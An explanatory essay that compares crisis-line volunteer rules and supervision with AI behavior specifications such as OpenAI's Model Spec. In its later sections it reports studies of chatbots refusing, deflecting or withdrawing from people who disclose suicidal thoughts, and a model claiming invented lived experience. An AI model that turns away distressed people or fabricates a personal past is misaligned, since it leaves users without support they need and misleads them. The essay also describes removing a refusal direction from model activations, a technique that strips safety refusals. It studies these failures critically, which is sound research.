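# Crisis-line volunteer training and supervision as a template for AI behavior specifications

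## Crisis lines, lay responders and AI behavior specifications

A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service that people in distress can contact without an appointment. WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2018), a guide to starting one, reports more than 1,000 worldwide. Many of the people who answer are lay responders, meaning trained volunteers, peers or paid workers who don't need a clinical license for the job. Since the 1950s, crisis-line organizations have developed rules, training and supervision so that lay responders can talk with strangers who may be in danger.

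AI developers now face a related task when they write behavior specifications, which describe how their AI models should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. A deployed assistant, meaning an AI model in public use together with the product and monitoring around it, also ends up talking with people in distress, whether or not its developer intended that. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots as mental health support. Lay crisis response is therefore one possible template for writing behavior specifications and for checking whether models follow them.

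### Origins

Chad Varah, a London vicar, took the first call to what became Samaritans on 2 November 1953. He had begun his ministry by burying a girl of 14 who had killed herself, and had later read that there were three suicides a day in Greater London. Suicide was still a crime in Britain, so the police were a poor choice for someone considering suicide to call. Varah wondered who such people might want to talk to if they did not want a doctor or a social worker.

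At first Varah answered the emergency phone and saw visitors himself. Volunteers soon joined him, running errands and keeping people company while they waited for an appointment. According to Samaritans, many visitors poured out their problems to the volunteers and then felt no need to see Varah. In February 1954 he handed the emergency phone over to the volunteers. As he recalled in an article by Samaritans, they would "befriend" callers, while he would select and supervise the volunteers, dismiss them if necessary, see the clients who needed more than befriending, and "make the decisions you are not competent to make." The volunteer service therefore had a limited role and a supervisor from the day it began.

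The Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center had a more clinical start. Nelson (2010) recounts in *Dr. Robert E. Litman and the crafting of a name* that the psychiatrist Robert Litman and the psychologists Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow opened it on 1 September 1958 with one phone line and a staff of five. Litman admitted that the name was inexact, since they planned intervention rather than prevention, but the founders wanted the word "suicide" in it to bring a taboo subject into the open. WHO credits the center with the first 24-hour crisis line in the United States, and community volunteers helped run it.

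Volunteers still work at the Los Angeles service, now under the mental health organization Didi Hirsch. Applicants need no experience in mental health, according to Culver City's recruitment notice, *Didi Hirsch Suicide Prevention Center*. They must be over 21, complete a six-week training and a separate suicide intervention workshop, and commit to a four-hour shift every week for a year.

Similar services opened in Berlin in 1956, in Australia in 1963 and in Buenos Aires in 1967. WHO links their early growth to the home telephone, which let people talk more privately than they could face to face.

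### Types of service

Most crisis lines are free or cost no more than a local call, and the caller (here, anyone who gets in touch, whatever the channel) need not give a name. Each contact, meaning one call, chat or text conversation, is usually separate from any other. WHO distinguishes two approaches. Some lines offer nondirective listening, a style that comes from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, in which the responder gives emotional support and leaves the caller to work out what to do. Others combine listening with problem-solving, in which the responder asks about suicide risk, explores options and steers the conversation toward some action.

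Samaritans belongs to the listening tradition. It has about 23,000 volunteers in the United Kingdom and Ireland, according to Samaritans' *70 years of listening*. It added email in 2002 and has more recently piloted online chat. Civil Society's *Samaritans bosses reject MPs' last-minute call to pause closures* (2026) reported in late November that the charity is going ahead with plans to close around half of its 200 branches. Samaritans answered more than three million calls last year, but its chief executive said that some people still could not get through, particularly at night.

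In 1974 Varah founded an international body for such centers, now called Befrienders Worldwide. Under its *Guiding policies and practices*, volunteers encourage callers to talk or write about their feelings and explore options, and keep their own politics, philosophy and religion out of the conversation. The centers also hold to self-determination, the principle that callers make the decisions about their own lives. Student Nightlines, which run mostly at British universities, use the listening approach with students. Trained student volunteers take contacts through the night and do not give advice.

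The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States is a network of separate centers that share a single number. It replaced the longer number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in July 2022 and widened the service from suicide to mental health crises in general. Contacts rose from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Holliday and colleagues, 2026). About two thirds of all contacts since the launch have been calls, and the rest texts and chats. The centers that Matthews and colleagues surveyed had between 1 and 309 counselors, with a median of 20, and 83% also answered other lines, such as local crisis numbers or information services for food and housing. Despite these differences, the centers work under common written rules. Following the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Policy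 for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), for example, was a condition of remaining in the network.

WHO found that people who use text and chat crisis lines tend to be younger and more distressed than phone callers, and that more of them have suicidal intentions and plans. They also generally do not use phone lines. Typing to a stranger is the form of crisis contact most like a conversation with a chatbot. If distressed chatbot users resemble text and chat line users, developers should not expect them to be milder cases than phone callers. This is an inference, and the studies behind WHO's finding are from 2013 or earlier.

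Peer support relies on shared experience. A systematic review, *Farmer Mental Health Interventions*, describes one farm crisis line whose paid staff were mostly former farmers, and another on which volunteers answered most of the calls with clinical social workers as back-up. Having farmed qualifies someone to support a farmer in a way that no license does. A deployed AI assistant lacks this qualification because it has no past of its own to share.

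### Who answers, and who is licensed

Volunteers at Samaritans, Lifeline in Australia and Suicide Écoute in France generally need no professional qualification, as *Experiences and wellbeing of Samaritans crisis line volunteers in Ireland* points out. Lay responders can also be paid. WHO lists paid paraprofessionals alongside volunteers and mental health professionals, and defines paraprofessionals as workers who have training or accreditation to some standard but are not registered with a professional body.

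The distinction matters most in the United States, where paid staff now answer most crisis-line contacts. In mid-2025, Matthews and colleagues invited the leaders of all 206 centers then in the 988 network to take a survey, and 159 did. Of those leaders' centers, 118 had only paid counselors, 40 had both paid and volunteer counselors, and one had only volunteers. These figures do not show how many counselors hold a clinical license, and a paid counselor may not have one.

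Some lines employ only professionals. *Reducing treatment delay for early intervention* describes a Mumbai helpline where psychologists, social workers and therapists took every call and psychiatric assessment was available in the same building.

Researchers have not settled whether paying responders affects outcomes for callers. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found two studies that compared volunteers with paid responders and rated both at high risk of bias. One found no significant overall difference in outcomes. The other found that volunteers were more likely than paid staff to send emergency services without the caller's cooperation. Both studies linked more phone experience to better results, so differences in experience may explain some of the apparent effect of pay.

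### What a behavior specification is

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the document worked in March 2026, before the company reorganized it that October. At that time, the Spec contained hard rules and defaults. Hard rules were mostly prohibitions, for instance on helping with serious physical harm. Neither users nor the developers who build products on the model could override them. Defaults, such as a polite tone, applied until somebody asked for something else.

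Each rule and instruction had a level of authority, and in a conflict the model was to follow the higher one. In OpenAI's examples, the model should refuse a user who asks for help with a bomb, because a hard rule outranks the request. It should generally go along with a user who asks to be mocked, since the rule against abuse is only a default and ranks below a user's request.

For gray areas, the Model Spec listed considerations to weigh and gave short worked examples that usually paired a good answer with a bad one. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer is the plan, and the bad one is a lecture on whether such a company can be ethically justified.

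OpenAI uses its Model Spec as a target for training and a standard for evaluation. The document does not prescribe training methods, which differ for different parts of a model's behavior. OpenAI wrote it mainly for human readers: its own staff, users, outside developers and policymakers. The company usually aimed for behavior up to three months ahead of what current models did. To measure how closely models follow the document, it built Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the document's statements as possible with a few examples each. Newer models scored better than older ones, though OpenAI attributes a small part of that gain to testing old models against policies written after them.

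The company gives several reasons why its models still fall short of the specification. Training may lag behind changes to the specification, or may accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. No training process can cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then it may behave differently when the situation changes.

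Much of what protects a user lies outside the specification. OpenAI's examples include product features such as memory, along with monitoring and the enforcement of its usage policies. Saltz and Leibowicz sort the safeguards into layers: the model, the product around it, and the company policies that govern human and automated review. As of early 2026, Anthropic ran a classifier (a separate program that sorts messages into categories) for suicide and self-harm that put a banner with crisis resources on the user's screen. Companies may also send human reviewers some conversations that suggest an imminent threat. These safeguards can fail independently. The banner may appear next to a reply that breaks the specification, or the classifier may miss the danger even when the reply follows the specification.

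### The comparison, and three questions about it

Crisis-line rules and AI behavior specifications both set a standard for a responder who is not a clinician, cannot see the person and may meet an emergency. According to *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk*, phone responders work with little time and information, and often depend on callers to put suicidal thoughts into words. OpenAI similarly writes that its models can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely know the user's full situation. As for emergencies, WHO cites a US study in which 8% of suicidal callers had done something to harm or kill themselves immediately before the call.

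Neither WHO nor OpenAI draws this parallel. OpenAI compares its document to a written constitution, which needs case law to settle what the text did not foresee. Saltz and Leibowicz come closer, relaying a question from one of the people they consulted about whether chatbots could serve as "gatekeepers", the term for members of the public who learn to ask about suicide and direct people to help. The match between a crisis line's rules and a behavior specification is an inference from the features they share. It is limited because a crisis line exists for people in crisis, while a behavior specification also has to cover cases like the tobacco company.

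Any standard of this kind raises three separate questions: what the rules are, how the responder learns them, and how anyone knows whether the responder followed them.

WHO advises every crisis line to have a document of ethical standards that states how far a worker's involvement may go. These standards typically prohibit workers from meeting callers privately, discussing calls with friends and telling callers to follow a religious practice. Other guidelines cover risk assessment, referrals and when to contact a supervisor. An AI developer's behavior specification serves the same purpose, but only for the model. Rules about when a human reviewer steps in belong to company policy, so a fair comparison with a crisis line's whole rulebook has to include other developer documents as well.

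Crisis-line workers and AI models differ most plainly in how they learn. A new crisis-line worker receives the rules, discusses them, practices in role-play and then takes real contacts with a mentor alongside. Initial training usually lasts at least 20 hours, according to WHO. A model acquires its behavior through training that aims to match the specification but may not succeed. All of the shortfalls that OpenAI describes arise at this stage, and clearer wording alone would repair few of them. A developer who copied even the best crisis-line rules into a specification would still have to train the model to follow them reliably.

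Checking whether responders followed the rules is hard for both crisis lines and AI developers. Under Befrienders Worldwide's policies, centers do not record calls, although a colleague may occasionally listen in for training or support. This confidentiality protects callers but leaves less to review afterwards. Test scenarios like OpenAI's involve no real callers, so they avoid this problem but show only how a model handles the scenarios. Checks can also lead to changes in the rules. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline wrote its policy on imminent risk after two federally funded evaluations pointed to a need for more consistent practice among its centers.

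A responder can follow every rule and still not help. WHO cites a US study in which callers' intent to die had fallen by the end of the call, and an Australian study that found less suicidal thinking among young callers. Such measurements end with the call. Most callers are anonymous and most lines have only one call with them, so staff seldom learn what happened to them afterward.

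## What an unlicensed responder may say

The Samaritans in Hong Kong train volunteers to listen without passing judgment and to "refrain from giving advice". They also follow the charter of Befrienders Worldwide, whose member centers aim to tell callers what volunteers can and cannot offer. If a caller needs another kind of help, the volunteer may pass on information about other agencies. The center may also refer the caller, with the caller's informed consent and after the volunteer has consulted the center's leaders. At these centers, callers' right to make their own decisions includes the decision to die, where local law allows it.

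These rules permit some kinds of help and exclude others. The table gives the ordinary meaning of five kinds, with invented examples in which a caller asks whether to stop taking a prescribed drug.

| Kind of help | What the responder does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | Helps the caller put a situation and feelings into words | Asks what has made tonight so hard |
| Information | Gives a fact or a contact that the caller can use or ignore | Gives the number of a medical advice line |
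| Advice | Recommends a course of action | Tells the caller to keep taking the drug |
| Diagnosis | Names the condition behind what the caller describes | Says that the drug is causing the caller's low mood |
| Therapy | Treats a condition by a planned method | Works on the caller's depression over several sessions |

### Information and advice

Lay responders listen and give information. They do not diagnose or provide therapy, and many services also rule out advice. Keeping information separate from advice takes practice, and the Nightline Association's *Facilitation Guide* requires any student Nightline that wants accreditation to cover it in training. A fact can work as advice if the responder picks it to push the caller toward one choice. Strictly speaking, telling someone to ring a doctor is also advice.

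In practice, Nightline volunteers may recommend where to take a medical question but may not answer it. The Nightline Association's *Unintentional Harm Policy* (2025) is a template for calls about accidents, which each Nightline adapts. If a caller has a minor injury and wants medical care, the volunteer suggests ringing 111, the British medical advice line, or going to a minor injuries unit. If someone is in a critical condition and the caller can get help, the volunteer advises ringing 999 immediately. The volunteer "cannot diagnose any conditions" and does not work out which treatment would be correct.

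This limit has two separate reasons. Volunteers lack medical competence because they have no training, and callers have a right to self-determination. A psychiatrist who volunteered on a listening line would know enough to advise a caller about medication, but would still have to leave the decision to the caller. AI models' medical knowledge already far exceeds a typical volunteer's, which weakens the competence argument for limiting a model to giving information but not the self-determination argument.

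### How services differ

The role varies even among services that rely on volunteers. According to the *Crisis Line Responder Manual* (2023) of Distress Centre in Calgary, trained volunteers answer the crisis line, registered social workers provide counseling by appointment, and professional referral specialists answer 211, a line for finding community and government services. The volunteers learn a seven-stage model of crisis intervention and use it to guide the conversation, rather than only listening.

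Helplines also differ in whether they offer practical safety suggestions. *Suicide Calls Guidance* (Momtazian and McCarthy, 2024), a document for Nightlines, draws on conversations with established British helplines. Some of these helplines suggest steps for staying safe, such as putting dangerous items out of reach, and some may also suggest that a caller consider therapy or medication. Professionals usually staff the lines that do this. Nightlines have more latitude, but each must tell its volunteers how to respond when a caller directly asks for practical suggestions or asks whether to end their own life. A Nightline that wants its volunteers to decline such questions must still decide in advance how they should do so.

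Some evidence weighs against a purely nondirective style. Momtazian and McCarthy cite a 2007 study by Mishara and colleagues, who listened in on calls to a US suicide line. A supportive approach and good contact with the caller were associated with better results, such as fewer hang-ups. Solving problems together was also associated with better results, but less strongly. Being nondirective was not by itself associated with better results, and a mixture of directive and nondirective styles did best. These are only associations, and some callers may have been easier both to connect with and to help. Momtazian and McCarthy also cite a 2005 study by Thomas and Leitner, in which professionals preferred an authoritarian approach while clients found it most helpful to be treated as active participants in their own care. Together, the two studies favor a responder who offers suggestions but leaves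 the choice to the caller.

Services also disagree about how far volunteers may judge a caller's state of mind. Befrienders Worldwide lets centers call for medical help when a caller appears unable to make rational decisions. Nightline volunteers must not assess mental capacity because, as Momtazian and McCarthy point out, even healthcare professionals find it difficult.

### Peers and their own experience

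Responders on a listening line keep their own lives in the background, but on a peer line the responder's life is part of the reason to call. Distress Centre runs ConnecTeen, a phone, text and chat service for young people, and describes its responders as people of similar age who understand a young caller's perspective. Outside ConnecTeen's hours, the center's other crisis line responders take the calls.

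Peer responders still have to decide how much of their own story to tell. A teenage responder may understand a caller's trouble at school without mentioning their own. Disclosure can reassure callers that they are not alone, but it can also turn the conversation toward the responder or become advice. A caller wondering whether to stop taking a drug could easily take "I stopped taking mine and I was fine" as a recommendation, even though the responder is only describing their own experience. A rule against advice therefore has to cover personal stories too.

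An AI model has no past to disclose, but it can invent one. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier paper by Goel that uses the term "synthetic lived experience" for a model's claims to have been in similar situations. Such claims are false even if they comfort someone. A model could still truthfully offer the information that other people have described similar feelings.

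### Where the law draws the line

Illinois restricts who may offer therapy under the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which became law on August 1, 2025. As introduced, the bill barred any individual, corporation or other entity from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public except under the conditions it set, according to the synopsis in Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025). The final law, Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, is meant to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy, and to protect consumers from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems".

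The same clause includes a commitment to respect individual choice and access to "community-based and faith-based mental health support". Volunteer crisis lines and peer groups are natural examples of community-based support, although the clause does not name them. On this reading, people in Illinois may still listen to and support others without a license, as long as they do not offer therapy. An AI "peer" would have a weaker claim to the same treatment, because the clause lists unregulated AI systems among the providers that consumers need protection from.

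A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify because its developer may never offer it as a therapist, while some of its users treat it as one. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "gray advice" for cases where it is unclear whether a model's output replaces advice that normally only a licensed professional may give. The paper describes the Illinois law as a ban on language models providing mental health services, but the law's purpose clause is narrower and concerns therapy and psychotherapy. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether its model may talk with a distressed user at all.

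British law sets a different limit on what a responder may say. Momtazian and McCarthy advise Nightlines that a person is criminally liable for complicity in someone else's suicide only if they encourage or assist it. A volunteer who listens to a suicidal caller without trying to change the caller's mind does neither.

### Professional advice in behavior specifications

OpenAI distinguishes information from advice much as crisis lines do. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, lists sections on supporting users in mental health discussions and on providing information without giving regulated advice, the kind people normally get from a licensed professional such as a doctor or lawyer. When rumors spread in late 2025 that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice, OpenAI denied any change. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and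 legal topics stays the same*, the company's head of medical AI said that ChatGPT was never meant to replace expert advice but could help people understand medical and legal topics.

The examples in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) show how the company applied self-determination. In one, a user who has doubts about a partner asks whether to break up. In the good answer, the model says that only the user can decide and asks when things began to change, which a Samaritans volunteer could say almost word for word. In the bad answer, the model tells the user to move on. In another example, a user wants to stop talking to all their friends. In the good answer, the model gives mild advice, warning that this might leave the user lonelier and suggesting that they talk to someone they trust.

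OpenAI rewrote much of the document a year later. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not cover. The current version rests on five values, two of which bear directly on the responder's role. One is supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The other is care, which includes following relevant professional norms. It is not obvious which profession's norms apply to a distressed user with a medical question, since a doctor would assess the person and recommend something, while a crisis-line volunteer would do neither.

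The current Model Spec allows the model to do more than listen. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on users who might later regret a choice, such as sending an angry email. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its own guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made.

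Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution, which puts more weight on Claude's character and virtue, and thinks the latest revision may have widened the gap. A reviewer can check whether a reply contained a warning required by a rule, but has to judge the reply as a whole against a description of good character. Such a description still gives some direction where no rule applies. Rules depend heavily on their examples, and Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

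Nightline volunteers make clear that they are not medical practitioners and then carry on with the call. Similarly, when Goel and colleagues score AI replies, they count a disclaimer or a referral as a form of refusal only if it replaces a real response to the person.

### A question about a prescribed drug

Suppose a distressed person asks late at night whether to stop taking a prescribed drug. Some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly, and others may be causing the distress, so a responder who knows little about the drug or the person can't safely say yes or no. The answers below are inferences from each organization's general rules.

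A volunteer at a Befrienders center would say that volunteers cannot advise on the medical question, then ask about the distress and explore what the caller could do. If the center had details of a medical service, the volunteer could pass them on. A Nightline volunteer could borrow the questions from the policy on accidents: whether anyone needs emergency care, whether the caller can get help on their own, and whether the caller would like the details of a service. The volunteer could suggest 111 for the medical question. Nightline guidance also recommends asking about suicide when a situation is ambiguous, as it may be here. If the caller did not want a referral, the volunteer would keep listening.

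Under both approaches, a caller who turns down the referral could hang up without learning that stopping suddenly may be dangerous. Nightline volunteers, for example, give additional information only if the caller wants it. Distress Centre has a partial remedy, since a coordinator supports responders during calls and the center can connect callers, with their permission, directly to a team of professionals.

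A model that copied OpenAI's break-up example would handle the question badly, because "Only you can decide" respects the user but leaves out the fact they most need, that some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. Elsewhere in the 2025 version, OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It also lists wrong medication dosages among the mistakes a model can make, and asks models to express uncertainty and give users what they need for an informed decision. A reply following these principles would give that warning, ask which drug it is and what has happened tonight, and urge the person to speak to a pharmacist, the prescriber or an urgent medical line before changing anything. The 2026 passage on overlooked consequences supports the same reply.

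That reply contains more medical information than a volunteer would normally give, and "before changing anything" is advice. The advice is defensible because it keeps things as they are for a few hours while the person reaches someone qualified. It would be wrong for someone having a severe reaction to the drug, so the model has to ask about symptoms first. Anthropic's constitution, if Mowshowitz describes it correctly, would leave more to Claude's judgment of what an honest and caring responder would do. Here, that judgment would probably lead to much the same reply.

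### Whether a limited role requires refusal

Someone who accepts all of these limits might conclude that a responder who is not allowed to answer the question should decline, give a phone number and stop there. Distressed people may take anything further as medical guidance, and time spent with an unqualified responder delays contact with a qualified one. A fixed refusal is also much easier for a developer to test than an open conversation.

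The Nightline Association tells crisis-line volunteers to continue the call "in a listening capacity" when a caller declines other services. The volunteer refuses to give medical advice but keeps doing everything else the role allows. Two studies of AI models are relevant to whether the same approach would suit an assistant.

Judd and colleagues, from Sentio University and the safety organization UL Research Institutes, tested whether a model withdraws as a user discloses more signs of suicide risk. They recruited 43 US therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Over seven messages, each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, in an order randomized for that client. The participants wrote each message in their own words and sent it to OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in April 2025. After each reply, they recorded whether the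 model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, given a specific resource and invited further talk. The sessions produced 829 rated replies.

The model almost always showed empathy and encouraged people to seek support. It gave a specific resource, such as a crisis line's number, in 41% of replies and invited further discussion in only 14%. As the conversation went on, the model became more likely to name the risk, with the odds rising by 62% roughly every two turns, but less likely to invite further discussion. The estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% when a client mentioned past self-injury in the first message and 0.8% when the same disclosure came in the seventh.

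The study does not show why this happened. Every message added a new risk factor, so the number of disclosures rose with the length of the conversation, and the model might have stopped inviting further talk in any long conversation. The results also cover only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of disclosure, and only one person rated each reply. A missing invitation is milder than a refusal, since the user can write again. Judd and colleagues still consider withdrawal a hazard, because someone who has just disclosed something painful may feel dismissed and stop looking for help.

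In work from October 2026, Goel and colleagues studied refusal by giving eight models more than 3,200 social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Each model answered each post under four conditions: the post alone, with labels describing what the post expressed, with a response protocol developed by clinicians, and with both. Another model, GPT-5-nano, classified each reply by whether it engaged with the person and checked it for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the distress or giving inaccurate information.

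When the models were given only the post, three of them accounted for most of the refusals. Depending on the collection of posts, Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28%, Llama-3.1-8B 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini 3% to 7%. Faults were much more widespread. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model.

Telling the models what the posts expressed reduced refusals among the models that refused most, but it did not make their replies safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its share of faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Three other models also got significantly worse on these posts, and none got significantly better. The new faults included irrelevant or unreliable support services and unnecessary recommendations to escalate. Training a model only to refuse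 less might well have the same result.

The clinicians' protocol worked far better. By itself it significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and collection, and it reduced refusals among the models that refused most. With labels added, only 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault. The protocol distinguishes three levels of concern. In a crisis, the model should focus on immediate safety, crisis services and people the user trusts. At the middle level, it should acknowledge the user's feelings, ask directly about safety and encourage them to seek support. At the lowest level, it should respond with empathy and avoid unnecessary escalation. At every level the model may offer support but not clinical assessment or treatment, which is very close to a lay responder's role.

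Goel and colleagues also looked for the source of the refusals inside the models. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests, none of them about suicide or self-harm, and subtracted the average for harmless requests. The difference, *d*, is a direction associated with refusal. In Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, how far a post's activations pointed along *d* predicted fairly well whether the model would refuse it. To test whether the direction caused refusals, they removed it from each activation *h*:

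*h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂*

where *d̂* is *d* scaled to length one. This nearly eliminated explicit refusals of people in distress. The two models therefore seem to turn such people away partly through the same mechanism that blocks dangerous requests.

But removing the mechanism did not produce good replies. In a test on a subset of posts that included every post the model had originally refused, faulty replies to Reddit posts rose from 44.7% to 71.4% in Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. Both models also mentioned suicide or self-harm less often on these posts. The researchers then kept the protocol but restored the part of the refusal signal that it had suppressed in Phi-4-mini. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, yet only 3.7% of replies had a fault. Most of the protocol's benefit must therefore have come from its instructions for what to do once the model engaged.

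Some of the improvement may reflect agreement between the protocol and the list of faults, since members of the same team developed both and an automated judge scored the replies. The posts were single messages, so the study did not test whether a model would keep to the protocol over the long conversations that Judd and colleagues examined. It also did not measure whether anyone felt better or sought help. On another of the collections, Phi-4-mini still refused or deflected 18.5% of the subset with the protocol in place, about half its original rate.

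Goel and colleagues do not recommend abolishing refusal. A model may need to refuse firmly when someone asks for self-harm instructions, but it can still respond to the distress behind the request. For the person asking about a prescribed drug, a specification written this way would set out which part of the question the model should leave to a pharmacist or doctor, and what the model should ask next.

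## Required questions and room for judgment

Counselors in the 988 network must ask every caller about suicide, whatever the reason for the call. Much of the rest of the conversation is up to the counselor. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets out the requirements in enough detail to compare them with an AI developer's rules almost line by line.

988 Lifeline's original *Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) took effect on December 27, 2022, and replaced the network's 2007 risk assessment standards and its older policy on callers at imminent risk. It had a 12-month review term, which the network later extended to two years. The version described here is dated June 27, 2024, and was due for review on May 27, 2026, so a later version may differ in detail.

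988 Lifeline requires each center to have a written policy consistent with the network's, and counselors work under their own center's version. 988 Lifeline's supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, defines the terms and gives reasons for some of the rules.

### Two questions for every caller

988 Lifeline requires two questions. With the first, the counselor finds out whether the caller has thought about suicide today or in the last few days. The second is "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" 988 Lifeline recommends asking both within roughly five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a chat or text conversation, but the timing is flexible.

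Counselors may rephrase the required questions as long as they learn whether the caller has thought about suicide in the last few days, is thinking about it now, and has already made an attempt. To take an invented example, a counselor could start with "Has it been so bad this week that you've thought about killing yourself?" Asking "Are you safe tonight?" would not be an adequate substitute, because a caller could truthfully say yes after days of suicidal thoughts.

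The 988 Lifeline guide gives a separate reason for each question. Counselors ask about suicidal thoughts simply because the caller has contacted a suicide prevention service. Asking about the past few days also helps callers who are not ready to talk about the present. Someone may find it easier to admit to a terrible weekend, and talking about that can build enough trust for them to say how they feel now.

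Asking about action is more urgent because the counselor needs to know whether a caller has already done something dangerous before starting a long conversation. The question is about harm rather than suicide, so it can also reveal an injury that may be fatal even though the caller did not mean to die. The 988 Lifeline counts that as an attempt in progress too.

The service's mission is now a weaker argument for requiring a question about suicide. Since 2022 the network has invited calls about mental health crises in general, so a caller who wants help with panic attacks may be surprised by the question. The safety argument still applies to that caller, because a counselor on the phone cannot tell from the topic whether someone has been hurt.

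Asking every caller about suicide also means counselors don't have to guess whom to ask, an advantage 988 Lifeline does not mention. A counselor who asked only the callers who sounded suicidal would miss those who hide it well, and would probably keep missing the same kinds of people. Asking everyone works only if counselors actually do it, which depends on their training and supervision.

### What a yes leads to

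If the caller reports thoughts of suicide, the counselor must complete a safety assessment, a structured exploration of what the 988 Lifeline calls the four core principles. These are desire (the wish to die), intent (whether the caller means to act on that wish), capability (whether they could), and buffers (the reasons and supports for living that may hold the caller back).

Each principle covers several elements, some essential and some situationally specific. Counselors must explore the essential elements in every safety assessment. They listen for the situationally specific ones, which affect risk only when present, and explore those that matter for the caller. 988 Lifeline chose all the elements because research had linked them to suicidal thinking and suicide prevention experts had endorsed them.

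The policy has no formula for combining the answers, so the counselor has to judge whether the risk is imminent, meaning that without action the caller is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon. According to the 988 Lifeline guide, a counselor may reach that judgment when a caller states both a desire and an intent to die and has the capability to go through with it. That test does not include buffers, which are more useful for the safety plan. The counselor and caller build this plan from things like coping strategies, distractions and people the caller can turn to.

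If the caller reports having taken action, the counselor first checks the caller's immediate safety, including whether an attempt is in progress. If one is, or if the risk is imminent, further rules require counselors to work with the caller where they can and to send emergency services without consent only as a last resort.

The 988 Lifeline fits all of this into a three-phase conversation. In the first phase, the counselor connects with the caller and establishes immediate safety. In the second, the counselor listens to the caller's story, clarifies whatever is missing and develops a plan for safety. In the third, the counselor wraps up and offers follow-up if the caller needs it.

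Most of the assessment happens while the caller is telling their story. A caller who has explained why they want to die has already covered suicidal desire, so the counselor can ask about what the caller has left out. 988 Lifeline works this way because it holds that an accurate assessment depends on a real connection with the caller. A counselor reading a checklist aloud could cover the same elements but get less honest answers.

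| Step | What is fixed | What the counselor decides | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about suicide | Every caller gets questions about recent and current thoughts and about any action today | The wording and the exact moment | The service exists to prevent suicide, and staff must know whether it is safe to go on talking |
| Safety assessment | It follows any report of suicidal thoughts and covers all essential elements | The order, and which situational elements to explore | Every element can matter, but some do not apply to every caller |
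| Recognizing an attempt in progress | The definition | Whether this caller's situation meets it | Some cases are clear and others are complex |
| Safety plan | The center keeps a planning tool, and the counselor works with the caller | Which strategies and supports to include | The plan should fit the risks that came up in the conversation |

The fixed parts are mostly things the counselor must find out, and none requires exact wording. They are fairly easy to check, because a supervisor reading a chat transcript can see whether the counselor learned about recent suicidal thoughts, even if the question was phrased unusually.

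The discretionary parts are less clear. Counselors must explore situational elements when these are "clinically relevant", but many counselors have no clinical license and can judge relevance only by their training and the center's assessment tool. The policy is clearest at the start of a conversation and depends more on the counselor's skill as the conversation goes on.

### Authority and judgment in the Model Spec

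OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec instead gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules are the highest level. They are hard rules and come only from the Spec itself. System rules are next, and OpenAI sets these too but can vary them, for instance by the user's age. Developer-level and user-level instructions rank below these. Guidelines are the lowest level, and context alone can displace them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic.

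The rules that matter most to someone in distress sat at two levels. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was a root rule, so users could not lift it. The section on mental health conversations was only a user-level default. Under it, models were to acknowledge the user's feelings, avoid diagnoses and empty reassurance, and never change the subject or quit the conversation, but a user could ask for a blunter manner. This arrangement is a little like the 988 policy, which fixes the question but leaves its wording open.

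The two documents differ sharply in how much judgment their rules take to apply. A rule's level of authority doesn't show this, only who can change the rule. A 988 counselor needs almost no judgment to know when the duty to ask applies, because it applies to everyone. OpenAI's root rule on self-harm also covered people who had not mentioned suicide, but only where "context strongly suggests a credible risk". The model has to notice the risk for the rule to help, so the rule can fail whenever the model misreads a message, even though nobody can override it.

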